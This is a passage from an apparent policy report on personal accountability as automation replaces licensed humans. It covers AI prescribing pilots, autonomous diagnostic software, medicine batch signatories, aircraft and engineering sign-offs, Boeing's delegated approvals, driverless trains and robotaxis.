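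If the system handled 250 cases in a group without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Another 1,000 cases without one would lower that limit to about 0.24 per cent. At that rate, up to 240 of every 100,000 renewals issued in a year could contain a serious error.

Sampling finds common problems but is slow to find rare ones. If doctors check 5 per cent of renewals, the chance that they see at least one of *k* faulty renewals is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That chance reaches 50 per cent when 14 patients have received a faulty renewal, and 95 per cent when 59 have. With a 10 per cent sample, the numbers are 7 and 29. Reports from pharmacists and patients could reveal a problem sooner, but only if somebody recognises it as the software's mistake.

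Agreement with doctors is also an awkward measure. Doctronic's early results, at 91 or 97 per cent, would fall short of the standard the state set for Legion. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree on only nine renewals out of ten, a system can pass a 98 per cent test only if its cases are easier or its reviewers defer to it. Automation bias makes deference a real risk. A better test would have doctors decide each case without seeing the software's answer, then compare both decisions with what happened to the patient.

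The staged design still has a clear advantage over the rules for pilots and train crews, because each stage produces evidence for the next and the state can stop the pilot program at any time. With numerical pass marks for Nolla and Legion, the state has also committed in advance to what counts as good enough, which makes it harder to remove the doctor simply to keep to the schedule.

### A machine that diagnoses eye disease

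The FDA let software make a diagnosis without a doctor eight years before Utah's pilot. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system used in ordinary clinics to check photographs of the retina for blood vessel damage caused by diabetes. This damage can cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything. The system recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the images.

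The company, IDx, had first run a trial at ten primary care sites. Researchers led by its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no known retinal disease. Clinic staff without experience in eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes. An independent reading centre graded the detailed images without seeing the software's results.

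Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of them and missed 25, a sensitivity of 87 per cent against a target of 85 per cent. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others and referred 65 unnecessarily, a specificity of about 90 per cent against a target of 82.5 per cent. The company had deliberately recruited people at higher risk. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients have the disease, about half of the referrals would be false alarms, but fewer than 2 per cent of the all-clear results would be wrong.

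This is much better evidence than Utah had at the start of its pilot. The trial tested the exact task, with the staff who would do it, against a standard stricter than a typical examination. It did not compare the software with eye doctors, so it did not show that the software is better than they are. But many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, so the alternative to the software was often no examination.

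IDx also accepted liability for the system's performance when clinics used it as intended, and carried malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do the same, because they are best placed to manage the risk. A company willing and able to pay could therefore provide accountability without a licensed signatory, although a company cannot lose a medical licence.

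The FDA has since cleared two competing systems for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and in 2024 it cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. By 2025 it had authorised more than a thousand other AI devices, most of which assist a clinician instead of replacing one. Diagnosing diabetic eye disease is unusually easy to automate because the question is narrow, experts agree on how to grade the answer, and a doctor still treats whatever the software finds.

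### Decisions that lawmakers keep for people

US law treats software that reads mammograms differently from software that reads retinal photographs, although the two do similar jobs. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. To stay qualified, FDA regulations generally require the physician to have read at least 960 examinations over the previous two years.

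Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act because the quality of mammography varied badly between clinics, and its stated purpose was to catch more errors. Computers were not reading mammograms in ordinary practice at the time, so lawmakers excluded software only as a side effect of trying to exclude poorly qualified doctors. Under the regulations, the FDA may accept an alternative that is at least as effective as one of its standards. But the Act requires a physician to read the mammograms, so the agency probably could not approve software to read them alone, however accurate it was. Reactor operators are in much the same position, since their licences also come from a statute that predates the technology.

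California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an algorithm deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs. His argument is close to the tacit-knowledge argument, although a patient's history is at least partly written down.

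The California rule applies only to decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still automate approvals. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. The rule also makes refusals more legitimate, because patients can expect that a person has considered their case.

However, a licensed doctor may still give a case little consideration. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that licensed doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law requires doctors to consider the individual case, but it sets no minimum time, and a regulator would have to examine the insurer's records to find out whether they did.

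Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use software for administrative work, and for some supporting tasks with the client's consent. They may not let it conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions, and they must approve any treatment plan it produces. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. The state agency that enforces it also said the law would protect the jobs of thousands of behavioural health providers, a purpose regulators rarely state so openly.

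The exceptions in the Illinois law suggest that safety is not its only purpose. It does not apply to religious counselling or peer support, so people with no clinical training may continue to counsel others. A company cannot get permission to offer AI therapy by proving that it works, and a therapist cannot delegate a session to software that has done well in trials. The ban may still be sensible while the evidence on chatbots and vulnerable people is poor, but the law has no provision for relaxing it if the evidence improves.

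### Could software hold a licence?

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it. An earlier version died in the previous Congress, and this one has not become law. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025, is not specific to medicine. It would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm.

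State officials can suspend state law but not federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets anything other than a licensed human prescribe. Schweikert's bill would settle the second question, which Utah cannot do alone. Utah puts a physician's name on each prescription, which may help, though a court could decide that a name is not enough.

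Utah officials have asked the medical board to help them assess several long-term models for overseeing AI. In one, AI would work under a doctor's supervision. Another resembles the stages of a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then supervise the system as it does physicians. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have also proposed licensing AI medical services.

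A licence for software could do some of what a medical licence does. A regulator could test the system before it is used with patients, restrict it to certain drugs, test it again after each update, and withdraw permission if it performed badly. These rules might be stricter than those for doctors, who can prescribe almost anything after qualifying. Discipline would be harder to copy. Doctors take care partly because losing their licence would end their career, but that threat can't deter software, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. It would have to be large, because one flawed update could affect every patient at once.

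## Signatures on medicines and aircraft repairs: how personal accountability works

Under European medicines law, no batch of tablets can go on sale without the signature of a named individual, called the Qualified Person. Both this person and the manufacturer are answerable for a bad batch. The manufacturer can pay compensation, but the Qualified Person can lose their career. Aircraft repairs and engineering drawings need similar signatures. Unlike a pilot or a reactor operator, a licensed signatory decides before anyone is in danger and usually has time to look at the evidence.

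### The Qualified Person

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available before it can get permission to manufacture medicines. The directive sets qualifications for this person instead of creating a licence, but the effect is similar because the authority must check the company's details before it authorises the factory. The Qualified Person normally needs at least four years of university study in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related science, covering 12 listed subjects. They also need two years' experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, or less after a longer degree.

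The Qualified Person certifies each batch in a register, confirming that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation (the official permission to sell it). Inspectors must be able to see the register for at least five years. A batch from outside the EU also needs a full laboratory analysis in the EU, unless the EU has an agreement to rely on the exporting country's controls.

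The detailed instructions are in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. It gives a surprisingly short list of things that the Qualified Person must ensure personally:

- The company's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification.
- The company has met any additional national requirements.
- The register records the certification.

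The Qualified Person may delegate another 21 points to trained staff or outside firms. These include nearly all the checks that bear on whether the medicine is safe, such as laboratory results, factory audits and investigations of anything that went wrong. The signature therefore means that the Qualified Person has good reason to trust the people and equipment that examined the medicine, and rarely that they examined it themselves. The European Commission accepts that they must rely on the company's quality system, but expects them to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

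A manufacturer can therefore automate a great deal without changing the signature requirement. If the marketing authorisation allows it, the company can even judge a batch from measurements taken during production instead of testing the finished product.

The Qualified Person's own judgment matters most when production has deviated from the approved process. They may then certify the batch only if the ingredients, packaging and finished product still meet their registered specifications and a risk assessment finds that the deviation has a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy.

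The directive gives the signatory some protection. The company must provide whatever the Qualified Person needs to do the job, and must tell the authority immediately if it replaces them unexpectedly. The notification requirement makes it harder to quietly remove someone who refuses to sign, though it does not forbid the dismissal. But the directive also lets a manufacturer with the right qualifications act as their own Qualified Person, in which case the signatory is not independent of the business.

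Member states enforce these duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. National law determines any fines or prison sentences.

The EU is keeping the Qualified Person role in its new medicines directive, which enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Under a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), a suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a suspended person could not keep signing for another company. For medicines made at many small sites, one Qualified Person at a central site would answer for all the sites and have to audit and visit them, and the company would need to provide enough resources for the number of sites. The microreactor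 proposals raise the same problem of how much one person can oversee.

### Releasing an aircraft after maintenance

The licensed person who signs off an aircraft repair issues a certificate of release to service. The CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025), which sets out the British rule, allows this only when someone has verified that the maintenance organisation properly carried out all the work ordered, and when there is no known breach of the rules that endangers flight safety.

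The signature on a maintenance release covers only the work done. The CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* explains that the release does not necessarily mean the aircraft is airworthy. If a mechanic correctly replaces a wheel, the release covers the wheel. The organisation that manages the aircraft's airworthiness remains responsible for everything else.

In the EU, the signatory needs both a personal licence for the type of aircraft and an authorisation from the employer, which may be narrower than the licence. Signing off a major overhaul of a large aircraft normally involves at least three people, as EASA (2023) explains in a policy paper. The worker who does each task signs for it, and a licensed colleague verifies the work. A third person, also licensed, checks the whole work package and the aircraft's general condition before releasing it.

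Verification includes asking the workers about difficulties and inspecting what they have done. An experienced team doing a familiar job needs less of it than a tired team doing a critical one. But EASA says that the level "cannot be zero", and that the signatory cannot verify the work remotely or from paperwork alone. This is much stricter than the rule for medicines, which does not require the Qualified Person to see the batch. The difference is reasonable because a laboratory can test samples from a batch of tablets, whereas a loose bolt may go unrecorded unless someone looks for it.

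For small jobs, however, the person who does the work may also release the aircraft. In June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet and the captain was sucked halfway out. Cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed, and everyone survived. A maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen with bolts that were mostly too thin and had certified the work himself. He was named, licensed and free to refuse to sign, but the rules did not require anyone else to inspect the work.

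The licensed person can also become a bottleneck. In a one-person maintenance firm, nobody may release an aircraft while that person is away, according to a copy of the European rules published by ARLIS, Armenia's legal database.

### The engineer's seal

American states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on drawings for buildings, bridges and other works. An engineer may normally seal only work done under their "responsible charge", meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised it.

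Missouri's courts examined an engineer's personal accountability after two walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, killing 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the roof on long steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed separate rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and nobody calculated whether they could bear it. The project engineer argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections.

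The state revoked the licences of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings. Gillum had left much of the work to Duncan, but an appeal court held in 1988 that an engineer could not delegate the responsibility that came with the seal. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. The case is good evidence for having a named signatory, because each firm thought the other was responsible for the calculation. The seal established who was responsible, but only after the accident. A seal prevents an accident only if the engineer understands the responsibility it carries and does the checking.

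### What makes a signature more than a formality

A signature can improve safety if a named person knows the decision is theirs, can refuse, can see the evidence, and has something to lose by signing carelessly. The Kansas City engineers met all four conditions and still failed, so the conditions do not guarantee a good decision. But accidents in which one was missing show why each is needed.

In January 1986 Allan McDonald, the senior representative of the rocket maker Morton Thiokol at the launch site, refused to sign a recommendation to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. A vice-president of the company signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. McDonald was named and well informed, but his refusal did not stop anything, because his employer could find another signature. (NASA required the recommendation, not a licensing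 law.)

In September 2018, workers for Columbia Gas in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts disconnected an old gas main that still had pressure sensors on it. The sensors detected falling pressure, so the pressure regulators fed more and more gas into the live pipes. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings. No professional engineer had sealed the plans, because the state exempted utilities from that requirement. Massachusetts abolished the exemption within months, on the advice of federal investigators. Requiring a seal probably helps, but the problem here was access to evidence. An engineer might have sealed the same plans, because they did not show the sensor lines and the department that knew about the lines had not reviewed the work.

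A personal stake can also work against safety. Barry Cadden risked losing his pharmacist's licence, but as part-owner of the New England Compounding Center he also profited from every vial it sold. The company shipped drugs before it had the results of sterility tests, and its contaminated steroid injections killed more than 60 people in an outbreak that began in 2012. A jury convicted Cadden of racketeering and fraud in 2017, but not of murder, and he went to prison.

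A simple calculation shows why penalties alone may not produce refusals. Suppose a signatory thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a doubtful batch will cause harm that investigators trace to them, and that losing their career would cost them $2 million. The expected penalty for signing is $20,000. If refusing would cost them a job worth $100,000 more than the next best one, self-interest favours signing. More generally, they gain by refusing only if

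*p* × *V* > *R*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *V* is the cost of the punishment and *R* is the cost of refusing. Regulators can raise *V* only so far. Reducing *R*, by protecting people who refuse, may work better. Many signatories also refuse because it is right, but a safety rule should not depend on unusual courage.

The best-known refusal that prevented harm came from a government official, not a company signatory. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a new drug onto the market after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the physician reviewing the application, repeatedly sent it back as incomplete, despite about 50 approaches from the company. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, and the company withdrew its application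 in 1962.

Kelsey first withheld approval because she thought the evidence of the drug's safety was poor. Nobody had yet connected it to birth defects. She had an advantage over most signatories because she did not work for the company that wanted her approval. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug and could no longer sell it just because the agency had not objected.

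No refusal by a Qualified Person or an aircraft engineer is equally famous. This is weak evidence of how useful these professionals are, because a rejected batch or a delayed flight rarely makes the news, and it is hard to prove what would have happened otherwise.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would leave nobody properly responsible for the harm they do. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

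A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and the operator did not choose it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

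A licensed signatory may be able to fill the responsibility gap, despite an objection from Matthias. He considered something similar for software that diagnoses lung cancer and rejected it, arguing that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. His objection holds for a clinic with no specialist, but it does not rule out checking a sample, as Utah plans to do with automated prescriptions, or requiring a signature on the decision to put the system into use.

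A person can give that kind of signature without predicting each action of the machine. A Qualified Person cannot predict which patient will react badly to a tablet, but can still answer for whether the company made the batch properly. Similarly, someone could answer for whether a learning system had passed its tests and had limits on what it could do. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings. A system that keeps changing is harder to sign for, because the version that causes harm may be one that nobody approved. The signatory would then need to approve limits on how the system could change, or sign again after each significant change.

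The gap also differs between blame and compensation. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. But a court can order a company to pay for damage it could not have foreseen, and insurance can spread the cost, as Matthias noted. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. Compensation does little for any of these. A signatory could help most with active responsibility, since the signatory's job is to stop a bad release.

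### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warned that blame could fall on a person with little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

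Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but Elish pointed out that managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's water filters. She argued that people noticed the last mistakes more readily than the earlier ones.

In her account of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people, Elish identifies a cause in the rules. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it can no longer operate. If the crew then lose control, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under that standard, so only the pilots can have failed. Regulators certify the machine and license the human separately, which leaves nobody answerable for whether the two work together. Elish also discussed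 an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors later charged the car's safety driver.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, is an exception in Elish's account. People blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that the software had failed. Investigators had also traced the fault before most of the public heard about it. Elish concluded that an operator is more likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failure, when the accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator is visible and appeared to have some chance of preventing it.

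Elish chose these examples to illustrate misplaced blame, so they show that it happens but not how often. She also studied public perceptions, not court judgments. Still, the examples suggest that signatories should be less exposed to misplaced blame than operators, because a signatory can wait for another test, while an operator may get a few seconds to rescue a failing system. Signatories lose this advantage if they cannot refuse to sign or do not see the evidence, as with the doctors named on Doctronic's renewals once doctors stop reviewing each one.

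### Delegated approvals at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

Much of the early criticism was aimed at the pilots, as Elish's argument would predict. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the crews had not completely followed the company's procedures. Sam Graves, a senior member of Congress, suggested pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Investigators found that the crews had made mistakes, but also that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds.

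The FAA does not have enough staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers personally approve parts of the design on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

These engineers were named, knew the aircraft well and had the formal power to withhold approval. But their independence was limited because Boeing employed and managed them. In a 2016 company survey, later obtained by a House of Representatives committee, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

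In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the company kept the design. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not learn of these changes before making its decision.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Forkner had dealt with the FAA about training and had asked it to leave MCAS out of the manual. Prosecutors accused him of hiding the expansion of MCAS from the agency. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. He had neither designed MCAS nor approved it as safe, so convicting him would not have held the people who did those things accountable.

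Boeing avoided a trial in January 2021 by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about 0.25% of the company's 2018 revenue. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The government then agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Muilenburg, who had lost his job, paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors.

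The grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing far more than the prosecution, over $18 billion by the company's January 2020 estimate. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, but the managers under pressure to finish the aircraft on time would not personally have to pay. Personal licences would not necessarily have prevented the accidents, since Boeing already had engineers with personal authority to approve the design. The case is better evidence that signatories need protection from their employer. Congress accepted this in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual engineers and made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with their work.

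### What a licence adds to company liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody was careless. EU law already applies this to medicines, alongside the requirement for a Qualified Person's signature. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show who made the mistake. This avoids some of the unfairness that Elish described. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm, which may be a better machine rather than a more careful person.

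Strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets could cause a $2 billion disaster, and a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of one by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $2 million a year to society but only $100,000 to the firm, because the firm cannot lose more than it has.

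The railway in the Lac-Mégantic disaster had 25 million Canadian dollars of liability insurance and soon went bankrupt. Victims and other creditors eventually received a settlement of more than 400 million dollars, mostly because about two dozen other companies contributed. Canada responded by requiring railways to carry more insurance, up to 1 billion dollars for those hauling large amounts of the most dangerous goods. Compulsory insurance provides money for victims. It also encourages care if insurers can tell safe firms from dangerous ones and charge the dangerous ones more, but that is difficult when disasters are rare.

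The main advantage of a personal licence is that its holder can stop a particular release before it does harm, even when the company has decided to take the risk despite its liability. The threat of losing the licence also deters individuals whom a corporate fine would not affect, and their employer cannot take the penalty for them. Investigators can also use the signature to find whom to question. The European Commission says one purpose of controlling batch release is to let authorities quickly identify the people and records involved after a defect or recall. A personal licence does little for victims, however, since no engineer or pharmacist could pay for a disaster.

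Strong penalties could also make signatories too cautious, particularly when they cannot get clear evidence. A signatory may lose their career over a bad release but probably not over an unnecessary delay, even one that leaves patients short of a medicine.

US regulations require each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit that can reject a batch, but they do not require a Qualified Person, an individual with a prescribed degree, to certify it. American law can instead hold executives personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem, although he had not caused it himself. He was fined $250. Because this kind of liability falls on the person who controls the budget, it may do more to change a company's priorities than licensing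 an employee who depends on that budget.

Comparing the two systems could show whether the European signature makes medicines safer. Researchers would need to test similar medicines from both markets in the same laboratory and separate the effect of the signature from differences in inspection, prices and suppliers. Counting recalls would not be enough, because a stricter regulator may order more of them.

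## Driverless cars, metros and drones: what took the licensed human's place

Governments no longer require a licensed person on board some metros, ore trains and taxis, and instead hold the operating company responsible for safety. People still do part of the licensed person's job, mostly from control rooms, and some laws require them to be qualified. By contrast, EU law requires a named person to sign off each batch of medicine, even though the manufacturer is liable for any harm.

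### Metros on a sealed track

Engineers describe train automation in grades:

- **Grade 1:** a driver controls the train, and an automatic system brakes it if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal. American freight trains with Positive Train Control are roughly at this level.
- **Grade 2:** the train drives itself between stations. A driver in the cab closes the doors, starts the train and watches the track.
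- **Grade 3:** nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can work the doors and drive in an emergency.
- **Grade 4:** the train runs with no staff on board.

Without a driver in the cab, nobody watches for people or objects on the line. Metros deal with this mainly by keeping people off the track. The trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many metros have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which has run without drivers since the mid-1980s, mostly uses sensors that stop the trains if someone falls from a platform. When something goes wrong, the train can usually stop and wait for staff to reach it.

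In 2018, the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, with just over 1,000 kilometres of track. Most were new, but Paris has converted two lines that used to have drivers.

Serious accidents on these lines have been rare. In 1993 an automated train in Osaka ran past its last stop and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus because a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching its motors. It hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring 14 people. A driver might have braked in time. But in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a member of staff driving an empty train by hand on an automated line went the wrong way and hit a train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people.

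This record shows that metros can run safely without drivers, but not that removing drivers made them safer. Automated lines also tend to have newer signals and platform doors, which would protect passengers on a train with a driver too.

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto runs the largest driverless freight railway, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Its AutoHaul system cost about US$940 million. In July 2018 a train with nobody on board carried 28,000 tonnes of iron ore 280 kilometres to port. By mid-2019 driverless trains had covered more than 4.5 million kilometres. The trains are typically about 2.4 kilometres long, and controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

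Unlike a sealed metro line, Rio Tinto's track has level crossings, which the company watches with cameras, and animals can wander onto it. But few people live nearby, iron ore does not burn, and the company owns the mines, the track and the ports, so it does not have to share the line with passenger trains.

Australian law sets no general minimum crew, which made the change easier than it would be under the US crew-size rule. A railway needs accreditation from the national safety regulator and must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator approved driverless running in May 2018.

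AutoHaul has had accidents, including one in May 2024 when a driverless train ran into stationary wagons and derailed, injuring nobody. A more alarming accident in the same region involved a crewed train run by the rival company BHP. In November 2018 its driver climbed down to inspect a fault, and the train rolled away with 268 wagons. It travelled 92 kilometres before controllers deliberately derailed it. As at Lac-Mégantic, the stopped train was safe only while its brakes held, and having a crew did not guarantee that.

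### The safety driver in Tempe

Driverless cars must share the road with others, so their developers began by putting a person behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been watching a television programme on a phone.

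The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the staff in each car from two to one.

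The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing properly either.

The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in December 2020. Vasquez was at fault, but the case also fits the pattern of the moral crumple zone, because Uber had designed a job that few people could do attentively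 for hours.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had a problem with an inattentive safety driver too. Coren (2018) reported in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* that a Waymo minivan crashed in June 2018 after its driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the software. Later that year, Waymo received California's first permit to test without a safety driver.

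### Who answers for a car with no driver

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each car to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can remotely switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, for example, the car can propose crossing a solid line to get round it, and the supervisor decides whether it may. Supervisors need a suitable technical qualification, training and a driving licence.

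The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must put itself into a "minimal risk condition", normally by stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. So the law requires a supervisor mainly for unusual situations, and does not rely on their reactions to prevent a crash. The car's owner must insure the supervisor against liability.

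Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if a company of good repute and sound finances takes responsibility for how it drives. If the car needs somebody in the driving seat for part of the journey, that person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If it carries no such person, a licensed operating company must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and managers can be personally liable.

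The British safety standard requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is close to an equivalence test, but it compares the car with a good driver instead of an average one. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

California uses permits that it can revoke. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy its cars commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened the system in April 2026 and now requires 50,000 test miles at each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

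Fifty thousand miles is not much evidence of a car's safety. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 39 per cent chance. The DMV therefore has to rely on the rest of the application and on what happens after deployment.

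The new rules also cover things that used to depend on having a driver in the car. In 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. Police can now cite the company (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*), which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency area, where a police officer would once have waved a driver away.

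California still sets licensing and training requirements for people who drive or assist cars remotely, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Waymo's remote staff advise the car about confusing situations while the software keeps driving. They supply some of a driver's tacit knowledge, but only if the software detects that it needs help and sends a request.

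### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes (about 180 instead of more than 1,000) and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about three instead of 58) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

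An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found a similar result in a smaller set of data. It removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

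Robotaxis often drive empty, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in the institute's study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) objected that a crash has fewer people to injure when the robotaxi is empty. However, Waymo also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and airbags in its cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

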